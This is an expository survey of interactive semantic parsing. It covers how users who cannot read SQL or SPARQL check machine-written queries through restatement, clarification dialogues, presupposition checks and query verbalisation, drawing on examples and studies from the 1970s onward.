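# Interactive semantic parsing: how people who cannot read code confirm, clarify and correct machine-written queries

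## Checking a query written in a language you cannot read

Interactive semantic parsing systems translate ordinary language into computer programs and involve the user in getting the translation right. The semantic parser takes a question or command in a language such as English and produces a query or program that a computer can execute. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "How old is the youngest person", which a parser turns into a one-line query for the smallest value in the age column of a table of people. The database runs the query and the user gets a number. An interactive system adds a step to this process, such as describing the query in words, asking what the user meant, showing intermediate results, or declining to answer.

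These users know what they meant but usually cannot read the query, and the parser has only the words of the question as evidence of their meaning. Every method in this field tries to pass the missing information between user and parser without demanding more effort than users will accept.

Most of the research concerns databases and SQL, the standard language for querying them, and most current parsers are large language models. Studies often use two public collections of test questions. Spider has about 10,000 questions over more than 200 databases, and BIRD is harder. An annotator has written a reference query for each question, and parsers are usually scored by how often their queries return the same result as the reference.

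### Tables, and two queries that look alike

A relational database keeps its facts in tables. Each row stands for one thing and each column for one property of it. A schema is the list of a database's tables and columns and the links between them. One of the Spider databases concerns students and their pets, and *UnifiedSKG* (2022), a study of language models on structured data, gives its schema as three tables:

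| Table | Columns that matter here | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| `student` | `stuid`, `fname` (first name) | last name, age, sex, major, adviser, city |
| `has_pet` | `stuid`, `petid` | none |
| `pets` | `petid`, `pettype` (cat or dog) | age, weight |

The column `stuid` holds a unique number for each student, and `petid` holds one for each pet. The middle table has a row for each pet a student owns. A query to find out who owns a cat has to join the tables, which means matching rows that have the same `stuid` or `petid`.

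Now take the question "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". Zhong and colleagues use it to show how hard it is, even for experts, to pick the right query by reading. Here is a correct one:

```
SELECT fname FROM student WHERE stuid IN (
    SELECT stuid FROM has_pet JOIN pets ON has_pet.petid = pets.petid
    WHERE pettype = 'cat'
  INTERSECT
    SELECT stuid FROM has_pet JOIN pets ON has_pet.petid = pets.petid
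    WHERE pettype = 'dog')
```

And here is a wrong one:

```
SELECT fname FROM student
  JOIN has_pet ON student.stuid = has_pet.stuid
  JOIN pets ON has_pet.petid = pets.petid WHERE pettype = 'cat'
INTERSECT
SELECT fname FROM student
  JOIN has_pet ON student.stuid = has_pet.stuid
  JOIN pets ON has_pet.petid = pets.petid WHERE pettype = 'dog'
```

`INTERSECT` keeps the entries that two lists have in common. The correct query lists the students who own a cat and the students who own a dog, keeps the students on both lists, and then looks up their first names. The wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and keeps the names on both lists. Students can share a first name, so if Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the wrong query returns "Alice" although neither of them owns both.

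Both are candidate queries, meaning translations that a parser might consider possible, and the mistake is easy to make. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) includes a query with the same structure for the question "Which customers have both 'On Road' and 'Shipped' as order status?" The query intersects customer names, so it would go wrong if two customers shared a name.

Programming experience helps less than one might hope. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Eyal, Bachar and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which four software engineers, each with over five years' experience but no special expertise in SQL, judged whether complex queries matched their questions. The engineers were right in 34% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the queries matched. Four people are too few for the exact figure to mean much,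 but it gives no reason to expect better from users who have never programmed.

### Errors that run

A database engine can check whether a query is well formed, but not whether it answers the user's question. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on improving parsers from their past failures, separates syntax errors, where the engine rejects the query, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Finding a semantic error requires either a known correct answer or a person to check.

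Some semantic errors are still easy to notice, for instance when the query returns an empty table. A silent error is a query that runs and returns a plausible result but answers a different question from the one asked. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave twelve BIRD questions to twenty people who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial parser that ran on GPT-4o, and ten wrote their SQL by hand. The parser group submitted 120 answers, of which 65 were wrong, and 34 of those 65 were silent errors that returned a believable, non-empty result. Another 11 of the wrong answers came from a single session in which the system kept timing out, and without that session silent errors make up 34 of 54. They made up a similar share of the wrong answers from people who wrote SQL by hand, 26 of 43, so the problem did not begin with machine translation.

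One of the twelve questions was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten parser users submitted a query that searched for the letters "Adam" anywhere in the name. It returned 39 instead of the correct 21 because it also counted Douglas Adams and other authors surnamed Adams. A user who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to doubt 39.

Software can spot bad results instead, but only to a small extent. *SQLens* (2025), a tool that looks for signs of error in generated SQL, includes a check for abnormal results. On BIRD questions, with one baseline parser, 99% of the queries this check flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 16% of the wrong queries. So although an abnormal result is good evidence of an error, a normal-looking result is little evidence that the query is correct.

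### Three ways to go wrong

In the pets query, the parser misread a clear question. Hardly anyone who asks for students with both a cat and a dog wants two different students named Alice, one with a cat and one with a dog. Errors of this sort concern how the query is built. When Eyal and colleagues sorted 167 errors made by their own parser, the largest groups were wrong aggregates, such as a sum in place of an average (35 cases), and wrong joins (31).

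Other questions are ambiguous. *ABISS* (2026), which tests parsers through conversation, defines a question as ambiguous when two or more queries that are not equivalent are valid translations of it. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a request for "the average rental price per day" of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices gives ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $6/4 = $1.50. Neither is a mistake in SQL. All four language models tested averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and one of those also computed the alternative. Models could usually compute the interpretations they left out. Across 204 tests of this kind, they did so in 72–94% of cases once the request spelled out the missing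 interpretation. Only the user can tell whether $2.00 is an error, because that depends on what they wanted. Different kinds of ambiguity call for different clarifying questions.

Some questions need information that the database does not contain. *ABISS* gives the example "List the administrative staff in the engineering department", which has no translation if no table or column refers to staff. A parser may produce a query anyway, and so may a person. Zhong and colleagues describe a Spider table that lists orchestras with their founding years and recording companies. The table has no founding dates for the recording companies, but for the question "Which recording company was founded the earliest?" the Spider annotators wrote a query that returns the recording company of the oldest orchestra.

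Whether a question is ambiguous or unanswerable depends partly on how those terms are defined. *PRACTIQ* (2024), a dataset of conversations about such questions, calls a question ambiguous if it has several correct queries and unanswerable if it has none. By the same logic, *ABISS* treats a question that depends on a fact about the user as ambiguous, because each possible value of that fact yields its own valid query.

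When researchers call a query wrong, they usually mean that its result differs from the reference query's, but the reference may itself be wrong. *SpotIt* (2025), a method for checking whether two queries are equivalent, lists incorrect reference queries among the main sources of disagreement, along with ambiguous questions and real parser errors. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 240 Spider questions and corrected the reference for 61 of them. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a reference query that searches for a student as "timmothy ward" in lower case and finds nobody, so the parser's correct phone number counts as an error. Another ranks cars by a mileage column stored as text and returns the wrong car as the most economical. Two SQL experts reviewed two models' answers that the automatic test had rejected, and judged only about 37% of them wrong. Published error counts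 therefore include an unknown share of correct queries.

### What the system and the user can do

A restatement is a sentence that the system generates from the query so that the user can judge the query. The system needs only the query to generate it, and the user has to read one sentence. For the wrong pets query, a faithful restatement would be "first names that occur both among cat owners and among dog owners". The smoother "first names of students who own a cat and a dog" fits both the wrong query and the right one, so the user can't see the error. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) report this problem with their own restatements in *Did You Mean...?*, where subtly different programs produced sentences with the same meaning.

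Confirmation is the user's yes or no to a proposed interpretation, based on what the system has shown them and their own knowledge of what they meant. It takes little effort, and Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme call it a receptive task, in contrast to the productive task of rephrasing a request. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a system that refuses questions outside a fixed pool of templates, and argues that showing users the question before answering it takes less effort than explaining a wrong answer afterwards.

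A clarification question starts from an ambiguity in the user's words that only the user can resolve. Answering it takes an extra turn and some thought about a distinction the user may never have noticed, such as the one between an average of daily prices and a ratio of averages. Correction is harder still, because users have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and describe it. If an error has no visible sign, they have no reason to start.

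A system abstains when it decides not to answer a question, based on the schema or its own low confidence. This takes no effort from users at that moment, but they must either go without an answer or rephrase the question. Xu and colleagues report that, among commercial products, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects a question that its classifier marks as ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks a clarification question if the people who set it up have instructed it to.

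A clarification question or a restatement helps only if it suits the failure. A clarification question would not fix the pets query, because the user's words were already clear, but a good restatement might. No reply from the user will make a question about founding dates answerable from a table that lacks them. *QDA-SQL* (2024), a method for generating training dialogues, therefore has the system identify the type of question before choosing a response. This is sensible but limited, because a parser that has misread a clear question will still tend to classify it as clear and answer it.

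### Counting catches and false alarms

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran a user study with a parser that turned commands to a digital assistant into programs. They picked 100 programs in which the parser had low confidence. For each one, three paid annotators saw the original command beside a restatement of the program and judged whether the two meant the same. The majority judgment decided the result.

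| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users accepted | 31 | 37 | 68 |
| Users rejected | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system executes a program, here 68 of 100. Risk is the share of executed programs that are wrong, 37 of 68, or 54%. Both figures describe the system and its users together. Two other rates, calculated from the columns of the table, describe the users' judgement alone. The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that users reject, 30 of 67, or 45%. The mistaken rejection rate is the share of right programs that users reject, 2 of 33, or 6%. A user who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

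Risk depends heavily on how many programs were wrong to start with, and this sample was deliberately full of errors. If the same users judged 1,000 programs at the same rates, and 100 of those programs were wrong, they would catch about 45 of the wrong ones and let 55 through, so risk would fall to about 6%. They would also reject about 55 right programs, which is more than the number of errors they caught. The 6% rests on two cases, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. The better the parser, the more programs users have to check, and the more right ones they reject, for each error they catch.

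### What a user's "yes" is worth

A user's agreement is evidence that a program is right only to the extent that users agree more often with right programs than with wrong ones. In odds form, Bayes' rule puts it like this:

odds(right | yes) = odds(right) × P(yes | right) / P(yes | wrong)

In the table, users said yes to 94% of the right programs and 55% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.7. A yes was therefore some evidence that a program was right, raising the share of right programs from 33% to 46%. But a program that got a yes was still more likely to be wrong than right, even though these annotators had a restatement to compare with the command.

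If users see only the result, without the restatement, they can judge only whether it looks plausible, because people query a database for answers they don't know. A silent error passes this check by definition. Users who see 39 Adams will accept the count about as readily as users who see 21. The ratio of the two acceptance rates is then close to 1, so a user's agreement barely changes the odds that the query is correct.

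Ipeirotis and Zheng have some data on this from people who talked aloud as they worked. When participants using the parser voiced satisfaction during a task, they got the correct answer 57% of the time, against 38% for their other tasks. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.43). Among participants writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. There could still be a moderate link between satisfaction and correctness, because only four of the parser users had usable recordings and their remarks could concern any step of the task. These participants also knew SQL and could see the query, so they had more information for judging an answer than someone who sees only the result.

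Even a user who knew the right answer could approve a wrong query. If no two students in the pets database share a first name, both queries return the same list, and someone who knew every student would be right to accept it. The wrong query would start to fail when a second Alice enrolled. Automatic scoring has the same weakness. Eyal and colleagues found 49 questions in Spider's development set whose reference query returns nothing, so a wrong query that also returns nothing is scored as correct. They added rows to the databases until every reference query returned something.

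## Restatement and clarification dialogues of the 1970s and 1980s

The idea that users should approve a query before it runs goes back to E. F. Codd, the IBM researcher who invented the relational model, and his 1974 research report *Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User*. Codd's casual users consult a database now and then and don't want to learn a query language. In *Codd's Dream*, jpmonteiro quotes a passage in which Codd tells designers not to assume that such users remember anything from earlier sessions. A system therefore can't rely on them to know its notation or quirks.

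In the same year, Chamberlin and Boyce's *SEQUEL* presented the language that became SQL. They meant it for people such as accountants and engineers, and thought natural language or menus would suit the most casual users better.

### Codd's seven steps

Codd's plan for a natural-language interface had these steps:

1. Choose a simple data model. Codd used his own relational model, in which all facts sit in tables.
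2. Choose a high-level logic as the target of translation. The formal query then describes the facts the user wants and leaves the search procedure to the database.
3. Hold a clarification dialogue of bounded scope. The system asks what the user meant, but only about matters that the database covers.
4. Restate the formal query in English and ask the user to confirm it.
5. Separate the formulation of the query from the search. The database does nothing until the user has agreed to the query.
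6. Fall back on multiple-choice questions when the system cannot make enough sense of a free-form reply.
7. Let users define new terms by explaining them in words the system already has.

Codd and four colleagues built RENDEZVOUS on this plan. In *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978), they called it a "query formulation system", which fits the fifth step.

This invented dialogue in the RENDEZVOUS style uses the pets database. The user types "Which students have a Siamese?" The system has no entry for "Siamese", so it asks whether this is a type of pet, a city, a major or none of these. The user picks type of pet. The question also doesn't specify which details about the students the user wants, so the system offers a list, and the user picks first and last names. The system then restates the query as "the first and last names of every student who owns a pet whose type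 is Siamese", asks whether that is right, and searches the database only after the user agrees.

The order matters because users judge the query before a believable result can sway them. The drawback is that a short question takes several turns of conversation. Shneiderman, in *Improving the Human Factors Aspect of Database Interactions* (1978), listed long clarification dialogues among the possible disadvantages of natural-language interfaces, and some designers left out such dialogues altogether.

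One such system was User Specialty Languages (USL), a prototype that translated English into SQL. Vassiliou, Jarke and colleagues (1983), in *Natural Language for Database Queries*, explain that its developers wanted the system to do almost all the work of understanding and rejected dialogue because it was often lengthy. In their example session with a business school's alumni database, the user types "how many alumni have no donations?" and USL returns 3679 without restating the question. The equivalent SQL counts the alumni whose identifiers do not appear in the `giftsummary` table. If that table covered only recent gifts, 3679 would be too high, and nothing on the screen would warn the user.

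### Questions that assume something false

Confirmation would not catch the problem with the Siamese query. The restatement is accurate and the user was right to approve it, but the database records each pet only as a cat or a dog, so the search returns an empty list. The user may conclude that no student owns a Siamese.

The question presupposes, or takes for granted, that the database has a pet type called Siamese. S. Jerrold Kaplan's CO-OP system (1982) was designed to detect such false presuppositions. Stenton's late-1980s review, *Dialogue management for co-operative knowledge based systems*, illustrates the problem with the question "How many students failed CS100 last year?" If the database has no course called CS100, an ordinary system answers 0, and the user is likely to think that everyone passed.

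CO-OP runs the query first. If the result is empty, it checks separately whether each thing mentioned in the question exists in the database. If one is missing, it replaces the empty answer with a reply such as "I don't know of a CS100". The reply corrects the user whether they were wrong about the university or only about what the database records. For the Siamese question, the same check would find students and pets but no pets of that type.

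Other researchers widened the range of presuppositions a system could check. Gal and colleagues used integrity constraints, the rules a database enforces to keep its contents consistent, to check how things relate to each other as well as whether they exist. Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990), in *Natural language interfaces to databases*, give the example "Which course has more than one lecturer?" for a database in which every course has exactly one. The SQL for this question is easy to write but can never return anything. They argue that the system should tell the user about the rule instead of running the query. Mercer's system used the meanings of words. When asked "Has John stopped taking CIS153?", it could add to its "no" that John had never started, because a bare "no" suggests that he is still on the course.

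CO-OP's check adds no work for users when a query returns a result, but it also gives them no help then. Silent errors, such as the count of 39 authors named Adam, therefore never trigger it.

### Restating the question or restating the SQL

Kathleen McKeown wrote a component for CO-OP that restated the user's question before the search. She used a distinction from linguistics between given information, which a speaker takes for granted, and new information, which in a question is what the speaker wants to find out. According to Stenton, the restatement first gives what the question assumes, then the core question, and then any remaining restrictions.

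This helps with phrases that could attach to more than one noun. Stenton's example is a query for managers in a programming department who "manage projects with an interest in dialogue". The interest could belong to the projects or to the managers. The first row below follows Stenton's restatement, and the second applies the same pattern to the other reading.

| Who or what has the interest | Assumption | Question | Restriction |
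|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | There are projects with an interest in dialogue | Which managers manage those projects? | Search only managers in the department |
| Managers | There are projects | Which managers manage those projects? | Search only managers in the department who have an interest in dialogue |

In its new position, the phrase can describe only one thing, so a user who knows no grammar can see which reading the system chose. A restatement in the original word order would also have been ambiguous, like the smoothly worded restatement of the pets query, which fits both the right and the wrong SQL.

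But restatements of this kind come from the system's grammatical analysis of the question, so they can't reveal a mistake that the system makes later, when it turns the analysis into a database query. The wrong pets query, for example, matches students by first name. The system might have analysed the English correctly and gone wrong only when it chose which column to compare. In that case, a restatement based on the analysis would correctly describe students who own both a cat and a dog, so the user would approve it and the database would run the wrong query.

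Eva-Maria Mueckstein's program Q-Trans, part of IBM's work on the Transformational Question Answering system (TQA), started from the SQL instead. It parsed the SQL into a tree that showed how the clauses fit together, then mapped the tree back into English. The resulting sentence describes the query that the database will actually run, so translation errors may show.

The drawback is that the restatement uses the database's vocabulary. In the alumni database, the SQL for "list all the alumni who live in detroit" selects rows from the `donors` table where `srccode` contains "al" and the city is Detroit. A word-for-word restatement would be "the last names and first names of donors whose source code is AL and whose city is Detroit". To approve it, users have to know that AL stands for alumni. They might also object to "donors", since the table includes the 3,679 alumni who have never given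 anything. A dictionary can turn "donors whose source code is AL" back into "alumni", but then users rely on the dictionary being right. Later methods of generating restatements face the same choice between wording that stays close to the query and wording that users find natural.

Vassiliou and colleagues report that users in a city government's planning department put 788 queries to TQA over twelve months, and that 513 of these (65%) were successful. They had no information on how the users were trained or how the queries were scored, so it isn't clear how many of the 513 answered the question the user had in mind.

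The commercial system INTELLECT also echoed its interpretation of a question. According to EDP Analyzer (1982), it pointed out any part of a question that it could not understand. When a value had more than one reading, such as "New York" the city or the state, INTELLECT listed the readings and the user chose one. Choosing from a list is easier than judging a single restatement, because users do not have to think of the alternative themselves. However, a system can offer such a list only when it has detected the ambiguity.

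These designs left open how often a system should interrupt the user. Stenton warns that if a system restates every input, users may become irritated or stop reading the restatements. He suggests that experienced users might ask for a restatement only when they want it. This saves time but gives little protection against silent errors.

### Menus and example records

Another way to prevent misreadings is to restrict what users can enter. In the early 1980s Harry Tennant and colleagues at Texas Instruments developed a menu-based natural-language interface, in which the user builds an English sentence by choosing words and phrases from menus. After each choice, the program uses its grammar to offer only the words that could come next, so the system can translate every finished sentence. In the pets database, a user might choose "find", "first names", "of students", "who own pets", "whose type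 is" and then "cat" or "dog", but "Siamese" would never appear as an option.

Building sentences from menus removes the unknown words and unsupported constructions that cause many failures in free-text systems. A sentence may still be ambiguous if the grammar allows two meanings. Shneiderman notes that menus need little training but can be slow and may offer few options.

Another advantage of menus, according to Copestake and Sparck Jones, is that users can see their limits. People tend to treat anything that accepts English as an intelligent agent, and then can't tell which questions it will handle. Natural-language interfaces were meant to help people who use a database too rarely to learn its query language, and Copestake and Sparck Jones argue that it is unreasonable to expect those people to explore what the interface accepts. In 1990 they considered adventure games the most successful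 application of natural-language interfaces, because finding out which commands work is part of the puzzle.

Williams and Tou, in *RABBIT* (1982), took a different approach, which they called retrieval by reformulation. Their system was for people with only a vague idea of what they wanted, or little knowledge of what the database contained. The user starts with a partial description, such as "computer", and RABBIT displays one record that matches it. The record is rarely the one the user wants, but it shows which properties the database holds and what their values look like. The user then criticises the record, and each criticism changes the description. RABBIT has five operations for this:

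- *Require* adds a property of the displayed record to the description.
- *Prohibit* excludes records with that property.
- *Alternatives* lists other values for it. Starting from a computer made by Xerox, for example, a user can widen the description to computers made by Xerox, Apple or Atari.
- *Specialize* offers narrower terms.
- *Describe* opens a new window in which the user can build a description of one part, such as the computer's disk.

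RABBIT also adjusts how much of each record it displays. A user who has asked only for a "product" sees its name, manufacturer and cost. Once the description includes "computer", RABBIT also shows details of the disk and processor. The surrounding details help clarify what a term means. "Manufacturer" could refer to a person, a nation or a company, but "manufacturer: Xerox" in the description of a computer almost certainly refers to a company.

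Users pick terms that the database already contains, so they and the system never have to agree on the meaning of an English sentence. The displayed record can also give users a concrete sign that their description is wrong, but it is less useful for confirming that the description is right. A record that fits both the user's description and the correct one won't reveal a mistake. And if the user wants a total or an average, no single record can show that the calculation is wrong. Williams and Tou called their prototype promising but wrote that only use by real users could establish whether the approach works.

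### Experiments comparing English with SQL

Researchers in this period ran user experiments mostly to test whether people should query databases in English at all. Shneiderman gave people brief training in SQL and had them pose questions in both SQL and English. They asked about the same number of valid questions either way, but in English they asked significantly more that the database could not answer. Vassiliou and colleagues add that people who began with English made more errors than people who began with SQL. Perhaps learning SQL first gave people a better sense of what they could ask a database. Shneiderman had warned that natural language can give an illusion of unlimited machine intelligence, which discourages careful thought.

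In another laboratory study, Small and Weldon (1977) had novices use a simulated query processor. The novices formulated queries faster in SQL than in English.

A research group at New York University then compared USL with SQL in a field study and two laboratory studies. In the field study, eight people looked up information in the alumni database for deans and fundraising staff. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's summary, SQL did better on most measures, although natural language took less effort to use. Line problems, printing delays and a slow system caused many errors in the field study. Vassiliou and colleagues expected problems such as a bad interface and a lack of constructive feedback to hurt USL more than SQL. The field result is therefore much better evidence about one prototype under difficult conditions than about English as a query language.

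To avoid these problems, the group ran its second laboratory study with pencil and paper. The subjects were 61 students with little or no computing experience. All spent two hours learning about the alumni database. One group then trained for three and a half hours in SQL, and another trained for the same time in the English that USL accepted. A third group had only a ten-minute introduction to USL. Everyone wrote queries for the same fifteen tasks, and two examiners graded the queries.

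| | SQL | English, with language training | English, ten-minute introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17 | 34 | 10 |
| Queries "essentially correct" | 53.3% | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Mean score out of 10 | 7.14 | 6.89 | 2.83 |

The difference between the two trained groups was not statistically significant. The students who used SQL took longer, and their queries averaged 34 words, compared with 21 in English. The timing result conflicts with Small and Weldon's, though the tasks and training differed.

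For the 4.7% in the last column, "English" meant only the English that USL could process. Training mainly taught students to work around its restrictions. One model answer asked for alumni "whose last name is like S%", where the percent sign is SQL notation. Students without this training tended to describe a procedure instead, such as getting identifiers from one table and matching them with another. USL could not follow many of these instructions that a person could have followed. Modern language models have removed most of these restrictions, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether English or SQL would work better today.

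The scoring also hides the errors that matter most for confirmation. The "essentially correct" category included misspellings that a good system would catch. It also included minor errors of substance that would have produced a wrong result, as long as the wording of the task or the language might have caused them. A separate code covered solutions to a different request from the one in the task, close to what we would now call a silent error, but Vassiliou and colleagues do not report how many queries received it.

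They did ask students how sure they were of their approach to each task. Students who felt surer tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.33, so confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Even with the task and their own query in front of them, students had only a rough idea of whether they were right.

None of these experiments tested confirmation. The students in the pencil-and-paper study worked without a running system, so they had no restatement to approve. The field study used USL, whose developers had avoided dialogue. Shneiderman examined which questions people asked, and Small and Weldon's main result was about how long people took to write their queries.

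Trials of individual systems did not measure how often users approved a wrong restatement. Tennant tested PLANES, a system designed to hold clarifying dialogues, and found that it understood 275 of 402 queries correctly. That figure measures how well the system interpreted the queries, not whether users noticed when it was wrong. More than a decade after Codd proposed that users approve a restatement, Stenton wrote that the effect of leaving restatements out was "as yet undocumented".

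## Restating a query as a sentence for the user to confirm

Ioannidis and Simitsis (2009) revived Codd's idea of restating the query before running it. In *DBMSs Should Talk Back Too*, they proposed that a database system translate its SQL into natural language and show the sentence to the person who asked. The methods below all start from the query itself, like IBM's Q-Trans and unlike McKeown's component for CO-OP.

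A program can write the sentence by filling in a fixed phrase for each clause of the query, by turning the query into a graph and reading phrases off it, or by using a neural network trained to describe queries.

### Filling in templates

This query finds the first names of cat owners. It is one half of the wrong pets query.

```
SELECT fname FROM student
  JOIN has_pet ON student.stuid = has_pet.stuid
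  JOIN pets ON has_pet.petid = pets.petid
WHERE pettype = 'cat'
```

A template is a phrase with blanks. A simple system might use "Find the [column] of [table]" for `SELECT`, "matched with [table] by [column]" for `JOIN`, and "keeping only those whose [column] is [value]" for `WHERE`. For the cat query, these templates give "Find the first name of students, matched with ownership records by student number, matched with pets by pet number, keeping only those whose pet type is cat."

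Each phrase comes from one clause, so the sentence includes every condition the system has a template for. But the reader also has to get through two joins that nobody would mention in conversation.

Templates also don't cover every unusual construction. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes SQLsynth, a tool that uses rules to explain SQL, with one step for each component of the query. If the rules don't cover a query, SQLsynth gives a language model some rule-based explanations as examples and has it write one in the same style. Unusual queries therefore still get an explanation, but it is no longer guaranteed to include a separate step for every component.

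### Reading a sentence off a graph

Koutrika, Simitsis and Ioannidis (2010), in *Explaining Structured Queries in Natural Language*, produced more natural sentences by first turning the query into a graph. For the cat query, the nodes are the three tables, the columns `fname` and `pettype`, and the value "cat". Edges link the tables to each other and to their columns. Nodes and edges have English labels. The program derives some of these from the schema, and a designer corrects or adds the rest. Here the designer would label the link from students to pets "own" and leave `has_pet` unlabelled, because that table only records which pet belongs to which student.

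The program must then choose a subject for its sentence, because SQL does not specify one. A request for students' names and the titles of their courses produces the same SQL as a request for course titles and the names of the students who took them. The program picks the most central of the main tables that supply columns of the result, meaning the one whose longest path to any other table is shortest. In the cat query, only `student` supplies a column, so the sentence is about students.

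Starting from the subject, the program moves along the edges and strings the labels together. Koutrika and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. Applied to the cat query, they would give roughly these sentences:

| How the program combines the labels | Restatement |
|---|---|
| Separate phrases for result columns, joins and conditions | "Find the first name of students for students that own pets. Return results only for pets whose type is cat." |
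| Joins and conditions blended along the way | "Find the first name of students that own pets whose type is cat." |
| A phrase written in advance for part of the graph | "Find the first name of cat owners." |

Koutrika and colleagues recruited "a few experts in SQL" to evaluate the sentences, because an expert can judge whether a sentence translates the SQL well. Two of the experts wrote explanations for comparison, and the others rated all the explanations from 1 to 10 for how comprehensible and natural they were. Ratings fell as queries grew, even for the explanations the experts had written. Sentences built from phrases written in advance often scored higher than the experts' first attempts.

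In another test, the experts saw only an explanation and had to write the SQL it described. The version with separate phrases worked best for this. Phrases written in advance made the meaning easier to grasp but the SQL harder to recover. This is a problem for confirmation, because readers can learn less about the query from the wording they like best than from other wording. Because all the judges knew SQL, the study can't show whether people who don't know it would understand the sentences well enough to reject a wrong one.

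The choice of labels also affects whether users notice a mistake. Koutrika and colleagues' default label for SQL's text-matching operator, `LIKE`, is "looks like". In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, one query counted Douglas Adams among the authors named Adam. The wording "authors whose name looks like Adam" would hardly have helped users notice this, but "authors whose name contains the letters Adam" might have.

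The Logos system uses the graph method. According to DARELab, the research group that presents Logos, it has default labels that work for any database, and a subject expert can add others. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of natural-language interfaces, reports that Eleftherakis and colleagues later extended Logos to more kinds of query, including those with `LIKE`.

### Restating SPARQL

SPARQL is a query language for data stored as short statements, such as "Brooklyn Bridge crosses East River". Each statement links a thing to a value or to another thing. SPARQL queries contain variables such as `?person`, and each variable stands for the same thing wherever it appears in the query.

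Ngonga Ngomo, Bühmann and colleagues explain in *Sorry, I don't speak SPARQL* why users need restatements. One question-answering system produced more than 50 interpretations of the question "What is the birth date of Li Ling?", including the birth date of a pole vaulter called Li Ling and the age of a sinologist with the same name. A date alone would not tell the user which Li Ling it belonged to.

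The program SPARQL2NL first writes a literal description of a query and then polishes it. For a query about writers and surfers, the literal version includes "?person's birth date is ?date and ?date is later than 1950". The program merges the two statements and replaces the variables with ordinary words to get "their birth date is later than 1950".

The evaluation had 115 participants, of whom 39 described themselves as SPARQL experts. Only the experts rated the sentences. On scales of 1 to 6, they gave an average of 5.31 for how well the sentences captured the queries and 4.56 for how well they read. Everyone did a comprehension task, in which they saw a description of a query and five possible answers and selected those that the query would return. The experts also did a version of this task with SPARQL.

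| Who | What they read | Mistakes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | SPARQL | 0.18 |
| Experts | Sentences | 0.28 |
| All participants | Sentences | 0.39 |

The experts worked faster with the sentences than with the SPARQL, but made more mistakes. Almost all the mistakes involved two faulty sentences. One used the passive incorrectly, and the other lacked the word "also", which would have told readers that an answer had to meet two criteria. Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues fixed both sentences and repeated the test with 13 members of their own research groups. Mistakes fell to 0.12 per question with sentences and 0.07 with SPARQL.

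This is better evidence about ordinary readers than Koutrika and colleagues' study, because most of the participants were not experts. It also shows how much one word can matter, and how readily people rely on a wrong sentence. But the participants had no question of their own to compare with the sentence. The task tested whether they understood a description, which is only part of noticing that a query is not the one they wanted.

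Ell, Harth and Simperl (2014), in *SPARQL Query Verbalization for Explaining Semantic Search Engine Queries*, describe a similar program called Spartiqulation. It picks a main entity, splits the query into paths that start there, and fills in a template for each path. A typical result is "The country that has the highest number of languages". To show how a restatement can be useful, they give the example of a user who asks for the second highest mountain on Earth. If the parser ignores "second", the restatement will describe the highest mountain, and the user can see what went wrong.

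Six people with SPARQL experience judged Spartiqulation's restatements. They gave the best mark for accuracy in 106 of 120 assessments, but the best mark for understandability in only 47. Some of the awkward wording came from names in the database. One restatement included "begin dates of things that have to artists that have the title 'Slayer'", because the database had a property called `toArtist` and the program had no better wording for it.

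Each team also compared the two programs, and each found its own better overall. Ngonga Ngomo and colleagues used two experts and an earlier version of Spartiqulation. Ell and colleagues' six judges found Spartiqulation easier to understand than SPARQL2NL in 74 of 114 comparisons, partly because SPARQL2NL sometimes left variables in its sentences. For example, SPARQL2NL produced "The number of ?uri's official languages is greater than 2" where Spartiqulation produced "countries that have more than 2 official languages". The judges sometimes preferred the version with variables, although they thought non-experts would find it hard to follow.

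### Sentences that fit two queries

A restatement is faithful to a query if it describes what the query does and readers would not think it describes a query that does something else. So if two queries can return different results from the same database, their restatements have to differ in a way readers can notice.

Merging sentences that share words is an ordinary step in text generation, but it can break this rule. SPARQL2NL, for example, turns two statements about people born in Boston into one statement with two subjects. A literal restatement of the wrong pets query would be "first names of students who own a cat that are also first names of students who own a dog". Careless merging would shorten it to "first names of students who own a cat and a dog", which reads smoothly but hides the error.

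SPARQL2NL has some protection against such mistakes, because several of its rules remove a variable only if it appears nowhere else. Koutrika and colleagues' labels might also have helped. When a query matches a table with itself on some column, their default label is "with the same" followed by the column's name. If the parser had written the wrong pets query in that form, the restatement would have mentioned "students with the same first name", and the user would have had a good chance of spotting the error.

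Accuracy ratings are a weak test of faithfulness. Judges who can see the query know which meaning to look for, so they can give an ambiguous sentence a perfect rating. Koutrika and colleagues' second test is better in this respect because the experts had to recover the SQL from the sentence alone.

### When a neural network writes the sentence

Training data for a parser consists of questions paired with correct queries. Researchers can use the same pairs in reverse to train a neural network to write restatements. The network takes a query as input and learns to produce the user's question. This method needs no templates or extra labels, and the sentences sound like something a person would type.

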